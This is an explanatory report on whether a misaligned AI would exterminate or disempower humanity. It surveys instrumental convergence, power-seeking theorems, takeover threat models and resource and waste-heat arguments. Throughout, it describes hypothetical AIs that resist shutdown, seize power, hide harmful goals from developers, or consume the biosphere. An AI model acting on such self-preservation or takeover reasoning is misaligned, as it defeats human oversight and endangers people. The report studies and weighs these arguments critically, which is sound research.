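# Would a hostile AI exterminate humanity? Instrumental motives for removing human competitors

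## The question and the ideas it rests on

Researchers who study the risks of artificial intelligence (AI) disagree about what a very capable AI would do with people whose plans got in the way of its own. Some expect it to kill them because that would be the simplest solution. Killing them would stop them from switching off the AI, building a second AI with other goals, or using land and energy that the first could use for something else. Others think this prediction is based more on the history of human conquest than on anything about machines. One could also take a middle position, that human and AI goals might well clash but an AI strong enough to kill everybody would usually have easier ways to achieve its own.

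These arguments concern a misaligned AI, meaning one that pursues goals its developers did not intend and would reject. Writers often call such an AI hostile, which is fine as long as the word means only that its goals conflict with human ones, whether or not it dislikes anyone.

Pessimists and optimists about AI mostly want the same thing but disagree about causes and forecasts. *Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2026) used language models to analyze what guests on the Lex Fridman podcast said about AI between 2018 and March 2026. On existential risk (roughly, the risk of extinction or an equally permanent loss), the study collected 106 pessimistic conclusions and 87 optimistic ones, paired them, and looked for the disagreements that led to the others. About 40% of these concerned causes, 26% were forecasts, and only 11% concerned values. Pessimists tended to describe a superintelligence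 whose goals had no place for humans. One group of optimists replied that AI lacks the drives that would lead it to do such harm, because people design it and it did not evolve. One podcast's guests are a narrow sample and the percentages are rough, but the written debate follows a similar pattern. For instance, Human Progress' *Why HAL 9000 Was Afraid to Die and Real AIs Aren't* makes almost the same case as these optimists. It argues that expecting machines to protect themselves "over-analogizes AI with biologically evolved organisms", when people control the goals of a properly designed system from outside.

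### Goals, and what serves them

A final goal is something an agent wants for its own sake, and an instrumental goal is something it wants because it helps the agent get something else. Someone who wants to see her grandchildren also wants a train ticket, but only until the visit is over. Saying that a machine "wants" something need not imply that it feels anything. Holden Karnofsky's Cold Takes essay *Why Would AI "Aim" To Defeat Humanity?* gives the example of the chess computer Deep Blue, which aims at checkmate in the sense that it works out where each move could lead and picks the moves that fit a plan ending in checkmate.

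The standard example of a dangerous instrumental goal is also about chess. The computer scientist Steve Omohundro (2008) argues that, without special precautions, a chess-playing robot will resist being turned off, try to break into other machines and copy itself, and try to acquire resources without regard for anyone else's safety, even if nobody programs it to do these things. The robot can't play chess while it is off, so if it ranks plans only by how well they serve its chess playing, it will prefer those in which it stays on. The reasoning about resources is similar. Omohundro (2009), in *AGI-08 Talk*, lists space, time, free energy and matter, and says that having more of these helps with almost any goal. He also says that the robot will behave "like a human sociopath obsessed with playing chess", a comparison that makes it easier to accuse him of picturing machines as people.

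He later extended the example in a passage quoted in Hot Air's *Why there will be a robot uprising* (2014). The robot believes that the roboticist will keep trying to unplug it, and so acquires the subgoal of "permanently stopping the roboticist". This is a small version of the extermination argument, and it has a gap. Permanently stopping the roboticist could mean killing him, but it could also mean locking the workshop, running a copy in another country, or making the robot so useful that he no longer wants to unplug it. The article says that a more logical robot is more likely to fight to the death, but being logical is not enough to make a robot choose that option over the others.

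The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave these ideas their usual general form. Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, set out two theses. The instrumental convergence thesis is the claim that agents with very different final goals would share some instrumental goals. In Bostrom's wording, certain "instrumental values" raise the chance of success for a wide range of final goals and in a wide range of situations, so that many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. He discusses five:

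- self-preservation
- keeping one's final goals unchanged
- becoming more intelligent
- better technology
- more resources

Even an agent with a modest final goal might keep using resources. One that wanted exactly 32 paperclips could make them, then spend more resources checking that there really were 32, and then checking that check, as long as it had no better use for the resources.

Bostrom hedged the thesis more than people who cite it usually do. A software agent that can copy itself may not care what happens to any particular machine it runs on. An agent may not find expansion worthwhile if the technology it needs would take too many resources. The presence of other powerful agents also complicates matters in ways he said nobody fully understood. He disliked Omohundro's word "drive" because almost everyone has reason to file a tax return, but nobody feels a drive to do it. His most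 important qualification is that the thesis allows predictions about which instrumental goals an agent would pursue, but not about the specific actions it would take. For example, it might be predictable that an AI would want to stay switched on, but killing people is only one of several ways it could pursue that goal.

Bostrom's second thesis, the orthogonality thesis, is that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal. He uses it to answer the objection that a mind clever enough to defeat humanity would also be wise enough to see that it shouldn't. By intelligence he means skill at prediction, planning and fitting means to ends. A mind could have all of these skills and care only about the decimals of pi. He argues that even if there are moral facts that would motivate anyone who fully understood them, an agent could plan superbly and still lack the faculty needed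 to understand them that way. He allows for a few exceptions. A very unintelligent system may be unable to have complicated goals, and a highly intelligent one that urgently wanted to be stupid might not stay intelligent.

The thesis is about which minds are possible, not how likely any developer is to build one with such goals. Bostrom thought a goal like computing pi would probably be technically easier to build in than human welfare. The case for extermination needs some guess of this kind about engineering, as well as the thesis.

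Together, the two theses imply that an AI could have a reason to kill humans without disliking them. Its final goal might not mention humans at all, yet it could still have a use for what they are made of. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, gave the classic statement of this idea in a chapter for the Oxford University Press volume *Global Catastrophic Risks* (Yudkowsky 2008). He wrote that the AI neither hates you nor loves you, "but you are made out of atoms which it can use for something else". Yudkowsky was imagining an AI with molecular nanotechnology, machinery that builds things molecule by molecule, and with the ability to rearrange all the matter in the solar system. Such an AI would not need armies or blackmail. People would die because the AI was rebuilding the place where they live and its goals gave it no reason to work around them.

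Eight years later, Yudkowsky made the same point in economic terms in an exchange with the economist Bryan Caplan. Caplan (2016) quotes him as saying that leaving you alive is an opportunity cost to a machine that wants paperclips. Caplan agreed that AIs are not "automatically nice" but found much of the surrounding vocabulary too full of jargon to judge. This report uses "the cost of sparing" to mean the share of its resources or time that an AI gives up by keeping humans alive. Yudkowsky's remark makes it plausible that this cost is above zero but doesn't establish how large it is. The size matters because an AI with even a weak reason to keep people around might give up a small share but not a large one.

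### What human expansion could mean

People who describe humans as being in an AI's way are often thinking of human growth, which can mean a larger population, more energy use per person, or the settlement of more territory, on Earth or off it. It can also mean developing better technology, including better weapons and better tools for controlling computers, or building more AIs.

These kinds of expansion can happen separately. A shrinking population can double its electricity use, and a few thousand engineers can build a new AI while everyone else carries on as before. They would also pose different problems for an AI and require different solutions. If the problem were electricity, more power plants might solve it. If it were a rival AI, a hostile AI would focus on some laboratories, data centres and chip factories, and hardly at all on the world's farmers. Anyone who argues that human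 expansion would give an AI a reason to kill everyone therefore has to specify which kind of expansion they mean and explain why stopping it would require everyone's death.

### Four outcomes

At least four different things can happen to people who lose out to an AI.

- Extermination is deliberately killing all or nearly all humans as a means to some goal. An AI that released an engineered disease so that nobody would be left to switch it off would be exterminating them.
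- Incidental killing is human death as a side effect of what an AI does for other reasons. Yudkowsky, Salamon and colleagues, in *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, describe AIs that harvest energy on which human life depends. The deaths do nothing for such an AI. It just doesn't stop for them.
- Containment is leaving humans alive while limiting their numbers, resources or technology. An AI might let people keep their cities and farms and destroy every factory able to make advanced computer chips.
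- Disempowerment with humans left alive is the permanent loss of their control over their future. People might go on living comfortably in a world where AI systems make every large decision and no vote, strike or lawsuit could change one.

The categories overlap a little. Disempowerment in general covers any permanent loss of control, including loss through death, which is why the last item needs its qualifier. People in containment would normally have lost control too, but people could lose control without being contained. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) point out in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* that humans could remain numerous and materially prosperous after permanently losing any meaningful influence over civilization's direction.

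Their paper also uses the word "extinction" only for the case where no living human remains. A catastrophe that killed billions but left survivors would not qualify. Extermination, as defined above, also includes the killing of nearly all humans. The difference matters a great deal for the survivors and for whether humanity recovers, but it matters less for the question of motive. An AI that had decided to remove human opposition might have no reason to hunt down the last few thousand people if they could do nothing to it.

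### Three claims that need three arguments

Much writing on the subject moves quickly between the claims that an AI would seek power, that it would take power from humans, and that it would kill them. But an AI could seek power without taking it from humans, or take it from them without killing them.

The case for power-seeking rests on instrumental convergence. Karnofsky argues in the Cold Takes essay that, whatever an AI is aiming for, it probably helps if nobody can turn the AI off, and that control of the whole world helps with just about anything. Other researchers have tried to turn this reasoning into theorems. The reasoning applies most clearly to systems that push hard towards some state of the world, and a useful AI might not be like that. AI Impacts' *Argument for AI x-risk from competent non-aligned agents*, a careful step-by-step version of the whole argument with objections,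 gives the example of a horse, which has goals of a sort and is economically valuable, but would plausibly be worth less if it zealously optimized for something.

The claim that AIs would take power from humans is stronger, because an agent can gain power without anyone else losing it, for example by earning money, trading, or building where nobody lives. Takeover means misaligned AIs seizing effectively all power from humans. They would need both a reason to prefer seizure to these other routes and the ability to win. AI Impacts lists doubts about whether they could win. The AIs would face humans equipped with the best available technology, including other AIs. Intelligence is only one of the things that help in acquiring power, and AIs may start without many of the others. Corporations also pursue narrow goals more competently than any single person, so anyone who accepts the argument for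 AI would need to explain why it does not apply to corporations.

The AI Impacts argument has two branches, only one of which requires killing people. In that branch, a vastly superior AI quickly destroys humanity because humans oppose its goals and so threaten it. In the other, AI systems gradually accumulate resources until they control the future. The page calls the outcome of both branches "extinction-level bad". The phrase refers to how bad the outcome is, though it is easily misread as a claim about how many people die.

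Bostrom's 2012 paper is more explicit about what the last step requires. An agent with a goal such as computing pi would often have reason to eliminate potential threats, and a footnote adds that humans might be threats and are certainly physical resources. In his account, though, the agent turns on humanity when it expects to compute more decimals by destroying the human species than by continuing to cooperate, so its choice depends on what it would lose under each option. The attempt could also fail. Sienicki and Sienicki stress that people live in scattered places and depend on modern infrastructure to different degrees, so an account of extinction has to explain why outside intervention, adaptation and survival would all fail.

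Even proof that an AI would seek power would not show that it would exterminate humanity after taking over, so the claims are worth keeping separate. If an AI has a 50% chance of seeking power, a 50% chance of taking over if it seeks power, and a 50% chance of exterminating humanity if it takes over, the probability of extermination by this route is 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5, or 12.5%. If the AI were certain to seek power, the probability would double to 25%, but people would still survive half of the takeovers. These numbers are invented, and incidental killing could happen without any takeover, so this is not an estimate of the danger.

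An AI might kill people because it wants the resources they use or consist of, though this would depend largely on how much it would lose by sparing them. It might see people as a threat because they have the power to shut down, modify or obstruct it (the human veto). It might end up in a conflict that both sides would have preferred to avoid, for example because of a commitment problem, where two parties would gain from a deal but cannot trust each other to keep it. Or it might dislike humans and want to harm them as an end in itself.

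## Whether almost any goal leads an AI to seek power over humans

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith has given one of the most detailed versions of the argument that AI will seek power over people. It has six premises, which Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, restates in roughly this form. By 2070:

1. It will be possible and affordable to build powerful AI systems that plan and act in pursuit of goals.
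2. People will have strong incentives to build them.
3. Aligned systems will be much harder to build than misaligned ones that still look attractive to deploy.
4. Some of the misaligned systems will seek power over humans in high-impact ways.
5. The problem will grow until all of humanity has lost its power.
6. That loss will be an existential catastrophe.

None of these premises refers to killing. The fourth depends on instrumental convergence. The third does too, because if power helps with nearly every useful goal, developers will struggle to find one that doesn't give an AI a reason to seek power.

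### A theorem about staying on

Suppose an AI can either accept shutdown, which leaves the world in a single state, Off, or stay on and then settle permanently into one of three other states, A, B or C. Nobody knows what the AI wants, except that it prefers some of these states to others and will go to the best one it can reach.

There are 24 ways to give the four states four different rewards, say 1, 2, 3 and 4. In six of them Off gets the 4, so the AI accepts shutdown. In the other 18, A, B or C gets the 4, so the AI stays on. Three quarters of the assignments therefore favour staying on. If staying on led to 99 states instead of three, the share would be 99%.

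*Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) proves a general version of this result. It uses Markov decision processes, a standard model in which an agent moves between states, each state has a reward, and the chance of reaching the next state depends only on the current state and the agent's action. A policy is a rule for what to do in each state, and an optimal policy collects as much reward as possible. Roughly, the paper shows that if the futures available after one option include a copy of the futures available after another, the option with more futures is optimal for most reward functions. "Copy" means that relabelling some states makes the smaller set match part of the larger one, as Off matches A in the example.

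The proof works by pairing assignments of rewards to states. If an assignment makes Off the best state, swapping the rewards of Off and A produces one that makes staying on best. Every assignment that favours shutdown therefore has a partner that favours staying on, but the assignments where B or C is best are left unpaired.

The word "most" has a narrow meaning in the theorem. Turner and colleagues start with any reward function, shuffle its rewards among the states in every possible way, and count how many of the shuffled versions favour each option. At least as many versions favour the option with more futures as favour the other. But the count weights every version equally, and they acknowledge that developers may be more likely to specify some versions than others.

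They also give a formula for power, which they understand as the ability to achieve a wide range of goals:

POWER(s, γ) = (1 − γ)/γ × E[V*(s, γ) − R(s)]

V* is the most reward an agent can collect starting from state s. R(s) is the reward for already being in s, which the formula subtracts because the agent can no longer change it. E is the average over the reward functions the agent might have. The discount rate γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count, and the fraction at the front stops the total from growing without limit as γ approaches 1. If each reward is an independent random number between 0 and 1 and the agent cares only about the long run, Off has a power of 1/2, the average of one draw, while staying on has a power of 3/4, the average of the best of three draws.

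This definition of power doesn't by itself imply that agents seek it. Suppose a direct road leads to A or B, while a detour can lead to A, B or C. The detour gives the agent more power (3/4 rather than 2/3). But two times out of three, the best destination is A or B, so the agent does better on the direct road. Turner and colleagues give a similar example.

The theorem needs strong assumptions. The agent must follow an optimal policy, the environment must have a finite number of states that the agent can fully observe, and the options must have the right symmetry. The main result about shutdown also assumes that the agent maximizes its average reward over the long run. The paper's example is a version of Pac-Man that has no score. Dying leads to one "game over" screen and staying alive leads to thousands of possible long-run patterns, so most reward functions favour staying alive.

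Turner and colleagues point out that real AI systems see only part of their environment and rarely behave optimally, and they say they have not proved that a superintelligent AI would seek power. Turner extended the theory to learned policies in *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022). According to *The Veto Variable* (2026), a paper on shutdown as an undesirable outcome for AI systems, Krakovna and Kramar reached a related result in 2023, arguing that agents that learn a goal compatible with their training would be likely to avoid shutdown in a new situation. The same paper notes that Turner has since warned against assuming that trained systems optimize reward. It leaves open whether today's most advanced systems represent shutdown as undesirable at all.

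Thorstad has a different worry, that the count depends on how one draws the tree. He imagines developers replacing the single Off state with "Dreamland", a large, inescapable network of harmless states in which the AI does things like count sheep. With 100 such states against A, B and C, about 97% of the reward assignments in the example would send the AI to Dreamland. If that were a good prediction, developers would have an easy way to make AI safe. If it's a bad one, presumably because a clever agent would see that all the sheep-counting states are much the same, then the number of states an option leads to is a poor guide to whether the agent will choose it.

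The second answer is more plausible, and it weakens the theorem as a forecast. The basic idea probably still holds, because the futures open to an AI that stays on differ more importantly than a hundred ways of counting sheep do. Some contain more paperclips and others more digits of pi, which would matter to agents with different goals.

Thorstad also doubts that shuffled rewards tell us much about any actual agent. He would rather help an old lady across the street than rob her. Swapping the values he puts on these two outcomes describes a possible person who would rather rob her, but it doesn't follow that he could easily have been that person. Adding blackmail and murder to the list of things he could do to her doesn't make him more dangerous either. Similarly, AI systems get their goals from training, and the rewards used in training aren't chosen at random. Turner and colleagues partly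 agree, since designers usually try to specify good rewards, but they think it may be hard to find rewards that don't encourage bad forms of power-seeking. Their theorem is most useful for describing what to expect from an agent whose goals we know nothing about, so how much it applies to a real AI depends on how much its developers know about its goals.

### When one option gives more power than another

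Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, tries to defend what is true in the theorem with fewer assumptions. Earlier proofs assumed that an agent adds up rewards over time or, in a model by Benson-Tilsen and Soares, that resources grow by particular rules. Tarsney uses ordinary decision trees, with choices, chance events and a finite number of final outcomes. Each strategy gives the agent a lottery, which assigns a probability to every outcome, and the agent picks the lottery with the highest expected utility. An agent has more power when it can choose from a wider range of lotteries.

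He then imagines an agent with random goals. No outcome is more likely than another to be its favourite, no pattern of preferences is impossible, and the agent isn't indifferent between all outcomes. Power is "weakly" convergent if such an agent is at least as likely to choose the more powerful of two options as the less powerful one. It is "strictly" convergent if the agent is more likely to choose the more powerful option, and "absolutely" convergent if it does so with probability 1. The answer depends on what it means for one option to be more powerful:

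| What the more powerful option offers | Strongest convergence that holds |
|---|---|
| All the lotteries that the other option offers, and some extra ones | Strict |
| All the lotteries that the other option offers, with room to improve on each of them in every direction | Absolute |
| All the other option's lotteries and some extra ones, but only after relabelling the outcomes | Weak |
| Room to improve on all the other option's lotteries in every direction, but only after relabelling the outcomes | Strict |

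These results cover several of the instrumental goals on Bostrom's list. Survival gives an agent at least as much power as destruction, because a destroyed agent has only one lottery left and a surviving agent could get roughly the same one by doing nothing. Free information can't reduce an agent's options because the agent can always ignore it. Money and computing power also count to the extent that they help with any goal. An agent would even accept a small enough risk of a bad outcome to get an option that allows improvement in every direction.

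Real choices are rarely this neat, because most open some possibilities and close others. Tarsney proves that no complete ranking of options by power could predict what random agents will tend to choose. Suppose there are four possible outcomes. One option lets an agent rule out any one of them, leaving the other three equally likely. A second option lets it raise the probability of any one outcome to one half, leaving the others at one sixth each. An agent that is happy with all but one outcome prefers the first option, which gives it a 100% chance of satisfaction instead of 83%. An agent that wants just one outcome prefers the second, which gives it a 50% chance instead of 33%. Which option a random agent is more likely to choose depends on whether such agents are usually easy or hard to please, and we can't know that if we know nothing about their goals.

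Convergence predicts more about an agent that has a good chance of absolute power, which Tarsney defines as the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty. Whatever the agent wants, no option can have a higher expected utility than absolute power, and nearly absolute power is nearly as good. He expects it to tempt most agents unless they already have very good prospects without it or would lose a lot by trying to get it. Convergence would predict much less about AIs in a world like the present one, where even the most powerful individuals are far from absolute power and pursuing more power is risky. This isn't especially reassuring, since the people most worried about takeover usually have in mind an AI that could succeed.

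Even absolute power in this sense need not be power over anyone. Tarsney imagines friends ordering pizza who are so deferential that each would accept any toppings another suggested. Each of them has absolute power over the pizza. Agents compete for power when they want different things and won't defer to each other, as would presumably be true of humans and a misaligned AI. But Tarsney offers no theorem about when seeking power means taking it from others, and he leaves the question for later work.

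### Useful things that are not worth pursuing

Having a billion dollars would help most people achieve their goals, but most people don't try to become billionaires. Gallow uses this example in *Instrumental Divergence* to argue that Bostrom conflates two claims: that power would be valuable to have and that an agent would be rational to pursue it. Pursuing power takes time, can fail, and interferes with other things. An AI whose only goal was to bring you a quart of milk as soon as possible would be mistaken to accumulate resources first. Sharadin argues in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence* that Bostrom's argument also needs an account of what it means to promote a goal.

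Gallow imagines a superintelligent agent called Sia with randomly drawn desires and asks which choices we should expect from her. Between any two options, he finds, she is exactly as likely to prefer one as the other. Biases can appear when she has more than two options, or when one choice leads to further choices. He finds three:

- She leans towards options that leave less to chance. An option with many possible results has an expected value close to the average, because the good and bad possibilities cancel out. An option with one sure result is more often the best on the menu (and more often the worst).
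- She leans towards keeping her current desires, at least in many simple cases, because a future Sia with different desires may not choose what the present Sia wants.
- She leans towards options that allow more choices later. If she can take today's prize or wait for tomorrow's, and so on for many days, only one of her possible plans takes the first prize.

He doesn't find a general bias towards survival, cognitive enhancement, better technology or more resources, which make up the rest of Bostrom's list. The bias towards further choices can even work against survival. Suppose Sia can take a safe option that ends the game, or play Russian roulette and face the same choice again if she lives. If she commits to a plan at the start, she will probably play, because so many of the possible plans begin with a round of roulette.

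The biases he does find may also be small. In one of his three-option examples, the favoured option has a 38% chance and the least favoured 29%. Even the bias towards keeping one's desires is disputed. According to *A timing problem for instrumental convergence*, giving up a goal is not in itself irrational, so rationality alone gives an agent no reason to preserve its goals.

Gallow and Tarsney can both be right about random agents because they mean different things by an outcome. In the tree with Off, A, B and C, the AI cares only about where it ends up. Gallow also lets Sia care about how she got there. If she wants to calculate pi, for example, she might prefer not to stop to repurpose humanity's atoms, even if stopping would let her calculate more digits in the end. When every outcome includes the choice that led to it, no two options share an outcome, so no option can offer everything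 another does and more.

Gallow is right that a real agent could care about the route it takes. But random desires in his sense give every possible history its own independent value, so Sia is no more likely to value two histories equally if they contain the same number of paperclips. An agent that wanted only paperclips would value those histories equally. Most goals that people have worried about depend on only a few features of the world, and agents with such goals would have much more use for general-purpose resources. So Gallow's result is a good reason to reject the claim that every distribution of goals would lead to power-seeking, but it gives less reassurance about an AI that only wants more of something.

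Gallow doesn't think the biases would clearly make Sia more likely to exterminate humanity. A world without people might be more predictable, but the outcome of trying to kill everyone would depend on how people responded, which could be very hard to predict. Humans might destroy Sia and so end her future choices, but their presence also gives her more decisions to make. They might want to change her desires, but they might also be useful to her in other ways. Gallow adds that even if the biases made extermination more likely, it could still be very unlikely. Someone picking a number between one and a billion is more likely to say 500,000,000 than 456,034, but will probably say neither.

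### How much power, and at what cost to others

Suppose that most agents would pursue power to some extent. Carlsmith's argument needs more than that, because plenty of humans pursue power without trying to rule the world. Thorstad breaks the argument into three increasingly strong claims:

- Goal Realization: some things, such as power, would make agents more likely to achieve a wide range of final goals.
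- Goal Pursuit: a wide range of intelligent agents would be likely to pursue those things.
- Catastrophic Goal Pursuit: they would be likely to pursue them so far that success would permanently and catastrophically disempower humanity.

Thorstad admits that money would help him with many of his goals, so Goal Realization is true of money in his case. He also pursues money, since he hopes to receive his salary every month. But he says he wouldn't rob a bank tomorrow even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the rule of law. Knowing that someone wants money is therefore not enough to predict that he will rob a bank, let alone try to take control of humanity. We would also need to know what else he values and how much.

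The obvious reply is that a misaligned AI lacks these scruples. The bank robbery example depends on a person with ordinary values. If a man cares about money, gives no weight to the law or the people in the bank, and is sure he won't get caught, it is hard to see why he wouldn't rob it. This is why Carlsmith argues first, in his third premise, that developers may well deploy misaligned systems, and only then, in his fourth, that some of those systems will seek power.

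Thorstad answers that misalignment comes in degrees. An AI that slightly overvalues people drinking green tea is misaligned, but nobody should expect it to overthrow governments. He describes two kinds of misalignment that would be severe enough to lead an AI to disempower humans. In "catastrophic underweighting", the AI gives far too little weight to the harm of disempowering humans. In "rapid swamping", the AI may give that harm substantial weight but values something else so much that an achievable amount of it outweighs the harm. For example, if an AI counts human disempowerment as a loss of a trillion points and each new digit of pi as a gain of one point, it will accept disempowerment for a trillion and one extra digits. An AI that lost interest in pi after the first million digits would not, so it matters a great deal whether an AI's goals can ever be satisfied.

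Developers can end up with an AI whose goals they didn't intend in several ways. They might reward the wrong thing, as in the computer scientist Stuart Russell's story of an AI that gives everyone tumours because that is the fastest way to test cures for cancer. Or an AI might learn a goal that matches the intended one only in training. One simple agent learned to open chests with keys, but when researchers put it somewhere with plenty of keys, it collected them and ignored the chests. Developers might also fail to notice a bad goal, especially since an AI that wanted to disempower humans would have good reason to hide it.

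Thorstad accepts that all of this can happen to some degree, but he thinks the examples are far too mild and often come from very simple systems. A modern language model can explain why collecting keys and ignoring chests would miss the point. He asked GPT-4o to imagine it was a superintelligence whose only aim was to cure cancer quickly, then asked whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up its research. It refused and gave sensible moral reasons.

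This is decent evidence against the old fear that a powerful AI would take a badly worded instruction literally because it couldn't understand what people meant. It is much weaker evidence about what an AI would do with real power. Under the orthogonality thesis, an agent could understand human morality perfectly without caring about it, and such an agent would probably give the same answer in a chat. Whether training produces AIs that care as well as understand is an empirical question, which neither side can settle by imagining conversations or counting reward functions.

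The two sides also disagree about who needs to prove what. Thorstad argues that the leading arguments don't establish Catastrophic Goal Pursuit and that a claim with so much influence on policy needs stronger support, though he doesn't claim to have shown that it is false. Tarsney is unsure how much weight to give the overall argument for catastrophe, but he notes that a 50% chance of power-seeking in the first superintelligent agent would be more than enough to worry about. These points are compatible. The arguments don't show that almost any AI would try to take over, but a severely misaligned AI with a good chance of success might well try, and nobody has shown that developers will reliably avoid building one.

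### From power to killing

None of these results is about killing, even on the most generous reading. Turner and colleagues conjecture that optimal agents which care enough about the future would tend to accumulate resources at the expense of other agents, but they say they don't yet formally understand when or why power-seeking would disempower others. Their result about shutdown has even less to do with extermination, because killing is only one way to avoid being switched off, as with Omohundro's chess robot, and the theorem doesn't distinguish between ways of staying on.

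Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne make a similar point about countries. A state that seeks power will not necessarily destroy its competitors, because it may care at least modestly about the people who live in them. An AI might want some power over humans but not want it enough to seek their extinction.

Keeping options open can even be a reason for an AI to leave people alive. Turner and colleagues give the example of a robot crossing a room that contains a vase. Under most reward functions, the robot would not break the vase straight away, because it can break an intact vase later but can't restore a broken one. Similarly, an AI that already had secure control of the world could choose between futures with and without humans, and killing everyone would permanently rule out the futures with humans. The comparison fails in one important way, because a vase can't switch the robot off, build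 a second robot or use the electricity it runs on. An argument that an AI would exterminate humanity has to show that these differences would make people enough of a threat or a drain on resources that the AI would rather kill them than work around them.

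## Humans in the way: land, energy and the side effects of an AI's own growth

An AI that had nothing against people could still kill them incidentally, by taking what they need to live. If it covered the world's farmland with solar panels, people would starve, whatever the panels were for. Even if it left the farms alone, it could build so much industry that Earth became too hot to live on.

Several researchers have estimated how much an AI would lose by holding back. Most put the loss at a very small fraction of what it could eventually own, but the researchers disagree about whether that makes anyone safer.

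### Taking the Sun and the biosphere too

Nate Soares is a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which has long warned that superintelligent AI could kill everyone. In *But why would the AI kill us?* (2023), he first argues that an AI could burn the whole biosphere for energy, much as animals eat plants. The extra energy would let it carry out its plans a little faster, and so reach a few more galaxies before they moved out of range. Soares recalls that burning a square metre of biosphere yields about ten times as much energy as collecting a day's sunlight from it, though he hadn't checked the calculation for years.

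*Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals* (Benson-Tilsen and Soares, 2016) puts the sunlight on an average square metre of land at about 10⁷ joules a day and the energy in its biomass at about 10⁸ joules. The biomass on all of Earth's land would then hold roughly 1.5 × 10²² joules, enough to run human civilization at its present rate of energy use for more than twenty years. An AI still confined to Earth might find this useful, but one that had surrounded the Sun with solar collectors would gain almost nothing from it, because the Sun gives off that much energy in about 40 millionths of a second. The atoms in human bodies would be an even smaller gain. Eight billion people weigh roughly half a billion tonnes, about one part in 12 trillion of Earth's mass.

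Soares gives two reasons to doubt that an AI would ignore Earth and mine asteroids instead. First, an AI that wanted a lot of energy might build a Dyson sphere, a shell or swarm of collectors that captures most of a star's light, and Earth would then freeze even if the AI never touched it. Second, the AI could take energy from both the Sun and the biosphere. An indifferent AI would have reason to take the biosphere's energy if it exceeded the energy needed to extract it, even with a much larger supply elsewhere.

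### When an agent leaves a region alone

Benson-Tilsen and Soares had already put this argument into a mathematical model. They divide the universe into regions, one of which could be where humans live. At each step, an agent distributes its resources among the regions and chooses an action in each one. Actions can use up or produce resources, and some are available only if the agent has the right resources. The agent assigns a utility to the final state of each region and tries to maximize the total.

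An agent is indifferent to a region if it gets the same utility whatever happens there, but it may still take resources from the region to use elsewhere. Benson-Tilsen and Soares call a plan a "cheap lunch" if it may need some resources to start but doesn't permanently use them up, and produces something extra. They give the example of solar panels, which eventually generate as much energy as it took to make them. If a cheap lunch using the region's resources would let the agent do better elsewhere than it could without them, every optimal strategy involves extracting something from that region.

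They extend the result to an agent that cares a little. Let u be the most utility the agent can get from all the other regions without any resources from the human one, and let U be what it can get from them with those resources. Let Δ be the largest difference that the state of the human region can make to the agent's utility. The agent will extract resources from the human region if

U − u > Δ

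The left side is roughly what the agent gives up by sparing the region, and the right side is an upper bound on how much the agent can care about what happens there. For an indifferent agent Δ is zero, so any gain is enough reason to take the region's resources. Such an agent leaves them alone only if they would be useless to it or if extracting them would use up at least as much as they provided. Benson-Tilsen and Soares find this implausible for Earth, given how easily humans have made a surplus from its resources. They use the result to argue against the physicist Frank Tipler's claim that resources are so abundant that powerful AIs would leave humanity alone.

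"Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals" uses a "Bit Universe" as its worked example. Every region is a row of 0s and 1s, and the agent wants as many 1s as possible. It can burn a digit, which permanently destroys it and yields a unit of energy, or spend a unit of energy to turn a 0 into a 1. If the agent doesn't care about the human region and has enough 0s to flip elsewhere, it burns every digit in the human region except perhaps one. If it does care about the 1s there, it still turns the 0s into 1s or burns them, even if humans liked the original pattern. So an AI that cares about the human region won't necessarily leave it as people want it, because it may care about something other than what they value.

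The theorem is much weaker than the example. It requires only that the agent do something in the human region that yields new resources. An AI that put solar panels on an empty stretch of desert, or bought copper from a willing seller, would satisfy it without hurting anyone. The agent in the Bit Universe burns nearly everything because burning a digit uses no resources and always yields some. On Earth, some resources would be much harder to extract than others, and an AI that took the easy ones might stop well before it had killed everybody.

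Benson-Tilsen and Soares list other limits. Their agent always finds the best plan and stands outside the world it acts on. The model handles other agents only by assuming that the main agent can predict them. Regions also affect each other only through the agent's stock of resources. A factory in one region can't heat or poison another, so the model leaves out the damage that an AI's industry might do by accident.

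### Industry and heat

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, writes in a comment on Soares's post that the by-products of rapid industrialization could wreck Earth's climate. He considers this accidental damage more important and easier to believe than a Dyson sphere blocking out the Sun, and he calls the energy in the biosphere a rounding error by comparison.

Heat alone could be enough. Nearly all the energy that machines use ends up as heat, whether it comes from coal or from a perfectly clean fusion reactor. Balbi and Lingam (2024), in *Waste Heat and Habitability*, work out what this would do to an Earth-like planet where some technological species keeps using more energy. They estimate the warming from waste heat as

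ΔT/T₀ = (1 + 4Q / ((1 − A) × S))^(1/4) − 1

T₀ is the planet's temperature without the waste heat (288 K, or about 15 °C, for Earth), and ΔT is the warming. Q is the waste heat per square metre of the planet's surface. S is the intensity of incoming sunlight, 1,360 watts per square metre for Earth, and A is the fraction of it the planet reflects, about 0.3. Human waste heat now averages about 0.04 watts per square metre, far less than the 2.7 watts of extra heating from greenhouse gases.

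Balbi and Lingam consider several thresholds. Rapid warming of 6 K might cause biodiversity to collapse worldwide. Warming of 12 K could make large parts of Earth uninhabitable for humans and other placental mammals. At an average surface temperature of about 330 K (57 °C), the planet could start losing its liquid water. According to the formula, reaching these temperatures would take roughly 500, 1,000 and 4,300 times the current amount of waste heat.

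Balbi and Lingam find that if energy use grew by 1% a year, an Earth-like planet would become uninhabitable within about 1,000 years. An AI's industry could grow much faster. Suppose it began with as much energy as humans use today, got it from nuclear fuel on Earth and doubled its use every year. After about ten years it would produce enough heat for 12 K of warming, and about two years later enough to reach the 330 K threshold, although the oceans would take longer to heat up. Balbi and Lingam don't intend the formula to compete with full climate models, and they think it probably underestimates the warming because it leaves out other changes to the climate.

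Solar power on the ground would add less heat, because much of the sunlight would have warmed the planet anyway. But panels absorb light that the ground would have reflected. By the same formula, covering the entire Earth with perfectly absorbing panels would warm it by about 27 K, though crops would die from lack of sunlight before the panels covered everything.

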